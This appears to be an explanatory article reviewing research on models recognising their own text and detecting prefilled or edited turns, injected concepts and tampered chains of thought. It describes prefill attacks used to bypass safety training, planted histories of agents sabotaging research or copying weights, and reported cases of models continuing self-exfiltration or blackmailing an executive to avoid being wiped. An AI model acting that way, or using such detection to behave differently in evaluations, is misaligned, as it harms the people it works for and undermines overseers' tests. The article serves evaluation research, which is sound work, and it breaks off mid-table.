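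But the researchers measured entropy rather than surprise, and entropy is not necessarily lower after the model's own words. Suppose a model begins 99% of its stories with "She" and 1% with "Once". After "She" it gives eight verbs equal probability, an entropy of 2.08 nats, and after "Once" it gives "upon" a probability of 1, an entropy of zero. If another writer begins the story with "Once", the model's entropy is therefore lower than it is after its own usual opening.

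However, low-temperature sampling, which favors likely tokens, can lead even a base model into more predictable text. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama continue web text at low temperatures, its entropy fell as the text grew longer, whereas at temperature 1 it stayed roughly flat.

The team also had base Llama read the five sets of answers. The answers from Llama's assistant version no longer stood out, so they aren't easy for every network with a similar design and vocabulary. But base Llama hadn't written those answers, so this comparison can't show whether a base model is more certain on its own text.

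The test with OLMo-3 32B addresses that question because each version of the model read its own answers and those of the five other models. The base version showed no gap. The version from the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers, showed one only under the assistant's marker. In a user's message or without markers, it was less certain on its own text than on the other models', which contradicts the idea that sampled text must have low entropy.

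Preference training then produced a gap in all three formats, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers widened it, mostly outside the assistant's turn. Since the gap appeared before reinforcement learning, a model doesn't need to practice on its own output to develop it. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's replies may be enough, because it makes the model more confident about such text.

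The OLMo-3 comparison also has a weakness, because OLMo-3's answers changed with each stage of training while the other models' answers stayed the same. A base model often rambles when it answers a question, so its own text may have been harder to predict than polished answers from five assistants, which could have hidden an advantage on its own text.

None of these tests separates recognition from familiarity. An assistant's own answers are the best examples of the kind of text it has learned to be confident about, so it could be more certain when reading them without registering that they are its own. The test suggested earlier for leniency would help here too, because it uses text from another source that is equally probable under the model.

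### How one token changes the next prediction

To find out how likely text might lower entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey varied one token at a time. They gave Llama a fixed context, for which its next-token distribution had entropy $H$. They then appended a token with surprise $S$ and measured the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction. For each context they tried 20 tokens, from the most probable to much less probable ones. Writing $\Delta H$ for $H' - H$, they fitted a straight line:

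$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The fraction on the right is the token's excess surprise relative to what the model expected. It averages zero when a model samples at temperature 1, so if the linear relationship holds, $\beta$ is the average relative change in entropy after the model samples a token.

The researchers fitted the line separately at the start of Llama's chat replies, in web text that the assistant version read, and in web text that the base version read. The slope $a$ was similar in all three conditions. The intercept $\beta$ was close to zero for web text with either version, but strongly negative in the chats.

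Suppose $H$ is 0.5 nats, $a$ is 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0 for web text and −0.3 for chat. These values are invented to show how the formula works.

| Surprise of the added token | Relative excess surprise | Next entropy, web text | Next entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | −0.8 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 nats | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2.0 nats | 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Text by another writer will usually contain more tokens like the one in the last row than the model's own text does. Each one raises the model's uncertainty about the next token, which could account for at least part of the entropy gap.

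The difference in $\beta$ is harder to interpret because all the chat measurements come from the first token of a reply, while the web contexts are passages of running text. The first word of a reply often determines what kind of reply it will be, so some of the drop in entropy may be due to the token's position rather than the chat format.

The team then tested whether an internal record of surprise causes the change. They grouped Llama's activations by how surprising the latest token was, averaged each group, and steered the model's first 40 layers toward different averages. Steering toward high surprise made the model's next prediction more uncertain, and steering toward low surprise made it less uncertain, even though the text stayed the same.

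They also built a series of points for the model's own entropy, but steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in web text. Researchers can evidently read a quantity from a model's activations even when the model's predictions barely depend on it.

Llama also represents surprise and entropy differently in its own text than in another model's. The team replaced the assistant's turns in conversations with Llama with turns from Qwen-2.5-3B, keeping the format the same. Llama's representations formed a series of points for each kind of conversation, and the two series ran in nearly perpendicular directions. However, Qwen-2.5-3B is a far smaller model, so its turns may have differed in quality as well as in source.

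### A topic settled before the first word

A person asked to think of a food and explain why they find it interesting will probably have one in mind before they speak. To see whether a model also has a topic in mind before it answers, the researchers had the base and assistant versions of Llama answer eight open-ended requests of this kind, 50 times each. For every request, the assistant version chose its most common topic more often than the base version chose its own, and it covered fewer topics overall.

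Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the assistant version commits to a topic before its first token. Its repeated answers show only that the request largely determines the topic, so the researchers also tested what happens when a reply departs from that topic. They took openings the assistant version had written in reply to a specific request, like the "Haggis is" described earlier, and prefilled each one after either that request or the open-ended one. They then measured entropy from the sixth token to the 300th.

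In all eight cases, the assistant version was more uncertain after the open-ended request, where the opening conflicted with what it would probably have generated. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, but the chart's caption and the discussion both match the one reported here. The base version was less uncertain after the open-ended request, perhaps because the opening narrowed a wide choice of topics.

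### Swapping the state behind the user's words

The team's other experiments tested what a model reports about its replies. The team told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. Llama had to answer a request, analyze its answer and give a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". In one of these experiments, described earlier, Llama accepted a prefill about haggis after the researchers swapped in the cached state of a request for haggis.

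The test covered five topics for which Llama reliably detected short prefills. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. After the swap, it fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

The reverse swap also worked. When Llama chose a food freely, it correctly answered that nobody had prefilled its response. After the researchers swapped in the cache from "Describe haggis", it answered that its own words had been prefilled. They got this false answer for all eight topics, but they tried the swap at several points and counted a topic if any of them worked. Swapping from the first generated token worked for five of the eight. The two kinds of swap changed the answer in opposite directions, so a general disturbance from editing the cache can't explain both.

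The swap could change the verdict even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyze it. The answer was still the same in both the text and the cache. Llama therefore seems to compare its answer with the earlier state only when it has to give a verdict, whereas surprise affects its predictions throughout a text.

To check whether the verdict also depends on surprise, the team split the effect of the swap into two parts. Adding only the part along the directions that represent surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder had the same effect as the full swap. Llama's verdict about prefilling therefore does not seem to depend on the representations that the team had linked to surprise.

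Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the cached state as the model's stored intention. But it comes from the user's words, so the swap may simply make Llama respond as if the user had asked about haggis. Llama could then accept a reply about haggis and reject one about pizza by checking whether the reply answers the question, without storing any plan of its own. Swapping in the cache from "Think of a food other than haggis" would help decide between these explanations. That prompt mentions haggis but should not lead the model to plan a reply about it, so if the swap still made Llama accept the prefill, the mention of haggis would be enough to produce the effect.

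### Planting a word in advance

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a related experiment on Claude models in which the user's request stayed the same. The user gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced an unrelated answer, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude models usually answered that it was an accident.

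Lindsey then repeated the experiment with concept injection, a form of steering that adds a vector for a concept. To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this vector while the model processed the sentence, before the forced answer, could make Claude Opus 4.1 accept "bread" as intended and invent a reason why the word had come to mind.

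Two controls on 50 pairs of sentences and words narrow the possible explanations. The vector for the forced word reduced denials more than the vector for a random other word, so the effect depended on the vector matching the forced word. Injecting the vector after the forced word, during the question about whether the model had meant it, had no similar effect. If the vector had only made the model more willing to talk about bread, it should have worked at that later point too.

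The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models Lindsey tested. In Opus 4.1 it peaked when Lindsey injected the vector slightly past the middle layer. Lindsey suggests that attention compares the word in the reply with the model's earlier predictions, which are still in the cache. Post-training might favor such a check because people often use prefills to get around a model's safety training.

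As in the cache experiment, it is unclear what the planted state represents. The vector comes from a moment when the model is about to discuss bread and the user has just mentioned it, so it might represent a plan to say "bread" or only the fact that bread is relevant to the conversation.

### Noticing an injection without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) examines another of Lindsey's experiments, in which researchers tell the model that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it detects one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

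Lederman and Mahowald repeated this test with two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and 821 concepts. At the most favorable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it did not name the right concept more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The researchers conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it is.

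One variant combined an injection with a word inserted into the assistant's turn. In Lindsey's original prompt, the assistant acknowledges the explanation with "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." When they injected nothing, neither model claimed to detect a thought, even though the odd word appeared in its own turn. When they injected the concept, the visible word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. For Qwen, the largest improvements were 17.7 percentage points in naming and 11.4 in detection. The models may therefore have inferred the concept partly from the text.

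Other controls cast doubt on the detection reports themselves. For injections at many of the layers, the models were about as likely to report a thought injected into a different model as one injected into themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model. Even at a setting where Qwen reported injections into itself clearly more often, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of cases and agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

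Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed to these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of introspection at some layers. But they are no longer confident in their earlier conclusion that models have direct access to their internal states. They had based it on the finding that a prompt about another model produced few reports of injections at early layers. That prompt was long, and equally long prompts about the model itself also produced few reports.

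These results don't directly test Lindsey's experiment with the forced word. A general response to anything unusual can't explain why a vector for "bread" makes "bread" in particular more acceptable. But Lindsey could adapt the control with another model by injecting "bread" and asking Claude whether a different speaker in a transcript had meant to say it. If Claude judged that speaker's word intentional too, the vector would be making the word seem to fit the conversation, and Lindsey's original result would no longer be good evidence that Claude consults its own intentions.

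The ability to detect injections may also be trainable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who used light fine-tuning to raise the detection of steering to as much as 95.5% without false alarms. In the paper's own experiments, the ability emerged in post-training, as the entropy gap does, and relied on many directions in a model's activations rather than one.

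### A vector for "I wrote this"

A model can also judge text outside its own turn. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed a small Llama model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. They counted how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a person's text on the same task. The rate ranged from 52.3% to 65.8% across four datasets, while the base version stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. In a test with pairs of texts trimmed to equal length, the model could barely distinguish its own writing from that of other assistants, if at all.

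Ackerman and Panickssery then compared the model's activations when it correctly claimed its own texts with those when it correctly denied writing other people's. They used the average difference as a "self" vector. Adding this vector to layers 14 to 16 as the model answered could make it claim every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny them all. Adding it also made the model claim a news report about election lawsuits. Removing the vector's direction from the activations reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%.

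The vector also worked when the researchers added it only to the tokens of the text and not to the model's answer. In the test with pairs, this could change which text the model identified as its own.

The texts that most activated the vector were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. The model therefore seems to rely on a learned sense of an assistant's style rather than a memory of writing a particular text.

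The model's own texts usually had lower perplexity than human ones, but perplexity predicted its judgments poorly, with correlations of at most 0.16. The model would often have judged more accurately by relying on perplexity alone. This fits the finding that explicit reports of prefilling do not rely on the surprise representations.

A study of the larger Llama-3.1-70B found a closer connection with entropy. G. had the model write summaries under 22 personas, then asked the default assistant whether it had written them. The more uncertain the assistant was on a persona's text, compared with the persona itself, the less likely it was to answer yes (a correlation of −0.81). Steering along a direction related to entropy moved the probability of a yes from about 0.05 to 0.99. Steering worked best on the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, made the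 model less likely to answer yes about its own text.

However, low entropy alone isn't enough for Llama to classify text as its own. Its predictions had very low entropy on famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, yet it correctly classified them as text it hadn't written.

G. suggests that the model may compare two likelihoods, much as the ideal judge described at the start does with $\Lambda$. When Llama played a distinctive character, its claims of authorship depended on how much less uncertain the character was about a text than the default assistant would have been. The default assistant may therefore stand in for the unknown writer. This could help explain why the judgments were lopsided. As a pirate, Llama claimed a dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. The evidence is correlational,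 and G. has not identified the internal circuit responsible.

### Why identical inputs still give identical predictions

None of these findings would let a model distinguish a token it sampled from the same token typed by someone else. The token's surprise is the same in both cases, and the researchers inserted every token they used to fit the line relating surprise to entropy.

The cached state for the user's request doesn't record which word was sampled either, because the network computes that state before sampling begins. Suppose Llama answers "Think of a food" with "Pizza" in nearly every run but samples "Haggis" once in 200. The cached state for the request is the same in all these runs and when a researcher prefills "Haggis", so Llama is just as likely to disown the word whether it sampled it or the researcher inserted it.

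Swapping a model's cache or injecting vectors into it can change its verdict on the same visible text, but the identical-input argument assumes that nobody has altered the model's internal state.

G.'s results help separate the effect of authorship from that of probability. The assistant version of Llama claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and it claimed the base model's summaries about as confidently. When G. raised the temperature to 2.5 or more, Llama often sampled words it considered improbable, and its confidence that it had written the summaries fell sharply.

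## Can models tell that their earlier words were inserted?

Some commercial models can detect text inserted into their own turns at better than chance, but they miss many insertions and almost never mention them unless asked. The main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. They studied only what the models wrote, so they could measure how often models detect insertions but not explain how they do it.

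### Planting an unusual preference

If a researcher inserts "I want to take over the world" and the model objects, it may be reacting to the content without recognizing that someone else wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions that avoided politics, ethics and anything with a factual answer. Removing duplicates left 1,527.

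The team asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences. For these questions, an answer favoring the other option is usually off-policy. Some weaker preferences still get through, since a model that picks one option nine times in ten would pass the filter 48% of the time.

The researchers then inserted text in one of three places:

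- **Reasoning.** A few sentences of reasoning lean toward the other option and break off mid-sentence, and the model continues from there. The closed models don't accept prefilled hidden reasoning, so for them this text went into a visible block, labeled as thinking, at the start of the reply.
- **The start of an answer.** An opening of 15 to 30 words commits to the other option and also breaks off.
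- **A past turn.** A complete earlier reply defends the other option. The user then asks for one final answer.

In the main results, each model had written the inserted text itself, but in a separate session where the researchers told it which side to take. Similarly, the "Haggis is" opening that Asvin G. and Lindsey moved from one request to another was the model's own text from a different conversation.

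Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. To test detection, they told the model that someone may have tampered with its earlier content, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. They counted "not me" as detection. A model showed resistance if its final choice departed from the inserted position, whether or not it identified the text as foreign. GPT-5 judged resistance from the continuation.

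### Detection without resistance, and the reverse

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, and it never flagged its own untampered answers. The table shows how often it either detected or resisted an insertion, but not both.

| Inserted text | Flagged as foreign | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
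| Start of an answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus resisted the inserted reasoning in 48.6% of trials. When the insertion was the start of an answer, Opus usually continued in the same direction, even in most of the cases where it later said the text was not its own.

The correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08 across all eight models, the three kinds of insertion and both directions of argument. This figure compares averages, so the two could still be related in individual trials. According to the figures in the table, Opus resisted about 68% of the inserted reasoning it flagged and 38% of the inserted reasoning it didn't.

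Even that link doesn't show that detection causes resistance, because the detection question came after the continuation. A model that had argued for one option and then chosen the other could take the contradiction as a sign of tampering. About half of Opus's explanations for flagging a past turn cited such a contradiction. In one, Opus pointed out that its reasoning favored saltwater while its answer was freshwater.

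A model can also resist a planted answer without recognizing that it was inserted. If it ignored the planted turn and answered the question afresh, it would return to its usual choice and count as fully resistant. Of the 596 continuations in which Opus resisted, 40.3% gave the usual answer without acknowledging the planted one. In others, Opus treated the planted answer as its own. For example, after a planted defense of open-plan offices, it chose a private nook and explained that its first answer had leaned toward what sounds good socially.

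Detection varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings, with a false alarm rate of at most 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing, although all of them sometimes returned to their usual choice. Each model had its own set of stable preferences, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

### Asking more helpfully

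Opus can detect insertions better than its answers to the quick question suggest. Under the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning. When they let it reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on these insertions was 96%, so its false-alarm rate can't have been above 8%. For past turns, reasoning or a detailed description of prefilling raised its balanced accuracy from near chance to about 70%. A question that didn't mention tampering gave lower accuracy than the standard one for every kind of insertion.

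Warning Opus at the start of the conversation also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also made Opus depart more often from its own untampered answer, with the rate rising from 1% to 12% in the past-turn setting.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also used this kind of prompting when they tested Llama. They told the model to look for unnatural phrasing, an abrupt change of style or an opening in someone else's voice. They therefore found the internal mechanism in a model that had been told to look for prefills.

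When Opus flagged inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited the structure of the reply, mainly the visible thinking label, which it rarely writes in answer to casual questions. But the two untampered answers that Wang and colleagues print for comparison begin with the same label. If the other untampered answers did too, Opus can't have used the label to tell the two groups apart, and its explanations cited a cue it hadn't relied on. If they didn't, the 95% mostly measures how well Opus spots an artifact of the method.

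### Style affects detection, preference affects resistance

To separate wording from content, the team had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments and conclusion. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%. Rephrasing made no difference to detection for Gemini 3 Flash. Once the team accounted for which option the text favored, rephrasing had essentially no overall effect on resistance.

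The direction of the argument had the opposite pattern. Compared with text that argued for the model's usual choice, text that argued against it raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 6.5 to 32, but the odds of detection by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.7. Part of the effect on resistance is built into the measure, because a model that always picks indie games could resist an argument for them only by picking something else.

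Another test suggests that models use style to detect insertions. When the team showed each model five of its own ordinary answers to imitate while writing the insertions, Opus's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's detection of inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance fell by less. The drop in detection is expected from the theoretical limit on detection, since imitation brings the inserter's distribution closer to the model's own.

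Tests with extreme styles show that some of the weaker detectors can detect insertions but lack sensitivity. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1.0% of insertions written in capitals with many exclamation marks, but 95.7% of those in a cute internet dialect full of stutters and misspellings. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of the insertions in capitals and 7.5% of those in the dialect.

The gap between resisting inserted reasoning and detecting it was clearest on serious questions. Wang and colleagues assembled 331 items about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking, again keeping only those on which a model was consistent. Opus resisted 86.8% of the inserted reasoning, but its balanced accuracy at detecting it was 52.7%, close to chance. It attributed the inserted reasoning to a leading question or its own poor thinking. For example, after a planted reply condemned someone for waking a niece for school,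 Opus reversed the verdict and called its first response absurdly overthought.

### Agents with someone else's history

Safety evaluators usually insert longer and more alarming material. In one of the team's tests, models received 500 synthetic records of AI agents taking harmful actions, such as sabotaging research or copying model weights without permission. The researchers cut each record shortly before another harmful step, presented it to the tested model as its own history and let the model take one turn. They then asked the model whether it had generated the earlier messages.

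Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" for 88% of the records. But the test had no control group of records in which the model itself had committed the misconduct, because it is hard to get current models to do so. A model that denied all wrongdoing, including its own, would therefore score 100%.

The team could include controls for harmless work. Six models completed coding tasks from SWE-bench, simulated office-style agent tasks and ordinary chats. The researchers then asked models about their own records and those of other models. The results depended heavily on the setting. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on coding and 52.3% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41.0% on coding and 74.0% on chats.

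The wording of the question mattered just as much. Naming prefill attacks in the question and requesting reasoning before the answer lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy on coding to 52.2%, although a similar change had helped it greatly with preferences. The same wording raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on coding from 54.3% to 78.0%.

Some of these answers depended on things other than authorship. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding work that had succeeded. When shown a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and said it remembered the whole thinking process. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. A high rate of "not me" answers is therefore little evidence that a model can recognize inserted text unless the model is also tested on its own work.

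The hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages, mentioned at the start, are another confound. They contained an encoded identifier that the transcript viewer did not show. Keeping these tags raised Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats from 10% to 34%. On coding tasks the rate fell from 51% to 43%, but this comparison had only 47 records per condition. Researchers can catch such artifacts only by checking the raw requests sent to the model.

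### Models rarely mention it

To compare models on the same material, the team took 198 conversations from two public datasets and replaced one assistant turn in each, usually with text from another model. Fourteen models then estimated the probability that the turn came from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, so it tended to give the original turns higher estimates than the replacements.

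None of the models had written the original turns in these conversations, so the test measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't match its neighbors, which it could do without any sense of its own style. In one conversation about crime near an address, the assistant's messages were short and casual until a long, formal list written by GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated an 85% chance of tampering because of the sudden formality, while GPT-4o-mini estimated 10%.

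Models that were good at detecting inserted text were also often poor at identifying which sentences had been replaced. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.12 out of 1 on this task, measured by F1. Often, the whole turn had been inserted but the model named only one sentence.

In a separate task, the models only had to continue the conversation. They mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of continuations, whether or not the researchers had replaced a turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned it at all. In one item, a paragraph about a software tool called LangChain appeared in the middle of a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue the conversation, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the paragraph.

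*Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by four members of the same team, including Africa and Souly, likewise described the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. But a model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't detected an insertion, because it may have no reason to mention one while helping with something else.

### What detection does to an evaluation

Detection hardly matters when a developer uses a prefill to set the format of a reply. An opening bracket, for example, has almost no style, and a model asked for a data record would probably begin with one anyway.

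The concern is greater for evaluators, because they use prefills to put models into states that rarely arise on their own. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which used prefills this way and reported that Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself to an outside machine once it believed it had begun one.

Suppose a model would continue 40% of the sabotage it had started itself but only 5% of the sabotage it recognized as inserted. If it recognized 88% of the inserted histories and treated the rest as its own, the evaluation would find it continuing the sabotage about 9% of the time. The evaluators would greatly underestimate how often it continues sabotage it started itself.

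The 88% figure for Opus doesn't establish that this happened, because the researchers asked about authorship after the model had acted. A model that can answer correctly at that point may not have used the information earlier. In the preference tests, Opus often followed text that it later said it hadn't written. On the ethical questions, it resisted most inserted reasoning but barely detected the insertions.

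Newer models were generally better at abandoning the harmful histories. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing about 94% of them, compared with 58% for Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model. Wang and colleagues say that this could reflect better alignment, a better understanding of which actions are harmful, detection of the prefill, or recognition that the scenario is a test. Opus 4.5 explicitly acknowledged the earlier misconduct in about 48% of cases, while most models did so in fewer than 10%. A model can acknowledge misconduct that it believes was its own, so acknowledging it is not the same as saying that someone else took the actions.

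Evaluators could test whether detection affects the result by running the same harmful histories in two versions, one as written and one rephrased to match the tested model's style. If detection falls sharply in the rephrased version but the model continues the harmful behavior just as often, detection probably isn't distorting the result. If the model continues it more often, the original evaluation made the model look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately and making prefills more realistic when the stakes are high.

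### Fewer models accept prefills

Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of models and providers, and only 23 reliably continued an unfinished assistant message. Anthropic used to encourage developers to supply such messages, called prefills. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, available in 2025, recommended them for enforcing formats, skipping introductions and keeping a character consistent in role-play. By October of that year, the guide limited prefills to Claude without extended thinking.

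Claude 4.6 and later models reject a prefill in the final turn, and Anthropic now recommends structured outputs or written instructions for controlling format. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a June 2026 forum post, quotes the error: "The conversation must end with a user message." Developers can still supply earlier assistant turns, so outside researchers can repeat the past-turn experiment on newer Claude models, but not the other two experiments.

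Some software hides this difference. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes an update to its agent software that automatically adds a user message when a conversation ends with an assistant turn. The request then succeeds, but the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the inserted one. A researcher who missed this would accidentally test past turns instead of answer openings, and Opus detected and resisted the two at quite different rates in Wang and colleagues' tests.

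Inserting earlier turns has also become more complicated, because editing a real conversation can now cause an error or remove the model's later reasoning, as described earlier. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can't avoid this by turning off that model's thinking. A conversation invented from scratch has no saved reasoning to lose, but a model might learn to treat the missing reasoning as a clue that the assistant turns aren't genuine.

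Anthropic still tests how its models respond to prefills, and its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to them than Sonnet 4.6. This result is closer to a measure of whether a model resists prefills than of whether it detects them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on self-recognition bias but none on prefill awareness. Wang and colleagues report detection rates for Claude models only up to Opus 4.6, which came several releases before Opus 5.5.

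## Editing a chain of thought compared with resampling it

Researchers also edit a model's reasoning to test whether it affects the answer, since a model can write several steps and then give an answer that the steps did not determine. Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Anyone who hopes to catch dangerous plans by reading a model's reasoning needs to know how faithful it is.

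### Planting a mistake

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into an assistant's reasoning to test whether its answers depended on that reasoning. The assistant, which had 175 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions after reasoning in a few sentences. They cut the reasoning off at one sentence, replaced that sentence with a mistaken version and let the assistant continue. If the final answer changed, the assistant was probably not ignoring its reasoning.

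In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, which was also wrong.

Averaged over the positions of the mistake, the answer changed in roughly 52% of cases on algebra problems and 7% on easy science questions. Reasoning raised the assistant's algebra score from 28% to 43%, but its science score was 96% with or without reasoning. The written steps therefore seemed to matter most where reasoning improved the score. One exception was a set of logic questions, on which reasoning improved the score by only one point but about 31% of answers changed.

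These rates probably overstate the effect of the mistakes. The assistant resampled the rest of its reasoning after each edit, and resampling alone can change an answer. Resampling from the unedited sentence would show how often that happens.

### Ignored or repaired?

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Suppose the answer depends on the written reasoning in a share $r$ of cases, and the model repairs the planted mistake in a share $c$ of those. If every unrepaired mistake changes the answer, then

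$$P(\text{answer changes}) = r(1-c)$$

A model that ignores its reasoning 90% of the time and never repairs a mistake has $r = 0.1$ and $c = 0$, so its answer changes in 10% of cases. A model that always relies on its reasoning and repairs 90% of mistakes has $r = 1$ and $c = 0.9$, which also gives 10%.

Current reasoning models often repair mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open-weight models on problems that all nine had solved. They inserted false mathematical facts, wrong steps, random characters, paragraphs from Wikipedia and the openings of unrelated arguments. Each model then continued its own edited reasoning eight times. Most models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem, although the smallest model did worse.

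The continuations show that the models responded to the edits. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. This share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. For example, after a false rule about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. It also stopped and refocused after a paragraph about slavery in the middle of a number puzzle. Repairs made QwQ-32B's reasoning about 18% longer after a false fact and 167% longer after a Wikipedia paragraph. If we looked only at the final answers of a model that makes such repairs, it could appear not to use its reasoning at all.

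Models cannot always repair errors inserted into their reasoning. *Process or Result?*, a 2025 study, reports that manipulated tokens at the end of the reasoning can mislead models into disregarding correct steps. An error there leaves the model little room to reconsider.

Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy in the study by von Recum and colleagues. They had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, keeping its content. This removed most expressions of doubt, leaving them in about 7% of sentences, and the original model continued in the same confident style. Several models then wrote reasoning about 60% shorter than before, even when the paraphrase covered only the first tenth. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, but their assistant's reasoning averaged only four sentences, so it probably contained less self-checking to lose.

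A model can resist or repair a step inserted into its reasoning without recognizing that someone else put it there, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did with inserted preferences. In *Current LLMs Seem to Rarely Detect CoT Tampering* (2025), a post cited by Wang and colleagues, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues conclude that current models seem to rarely notice when their chain of thought has been altered.

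### Sentences inserted into plans for blackmail

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared edits with text the model sampled at the same point. In their main scenario, adapted from a test by Anthropic, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant handling email at a consulting firm. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Another scenario involves whistleblowing.

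The team inserted short sentences that might discourage such behavior. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the current approach. They came from four sources:

- **Handwritten.** The researchers wrote the sentence.
- **Another model.** The sentence came from a different model's reasoning.
- **Same model, other context.** The model being tested had written the sentence in a different run.
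- **Resampled in place.** The model wrote many possible next sentences at the chosen point, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

After each insertion, the model continued to its final action. The main tests inserted text at the five points in each chain of thought where resampling had affected the outcome most. Insertions at randomly chosen points gave similar results.

Sentences from the first three sources changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the behavior.

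The team also examined the 128 characters before and after each insertion to see whether the model continued as before, acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table gives the percentage of each response.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
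|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
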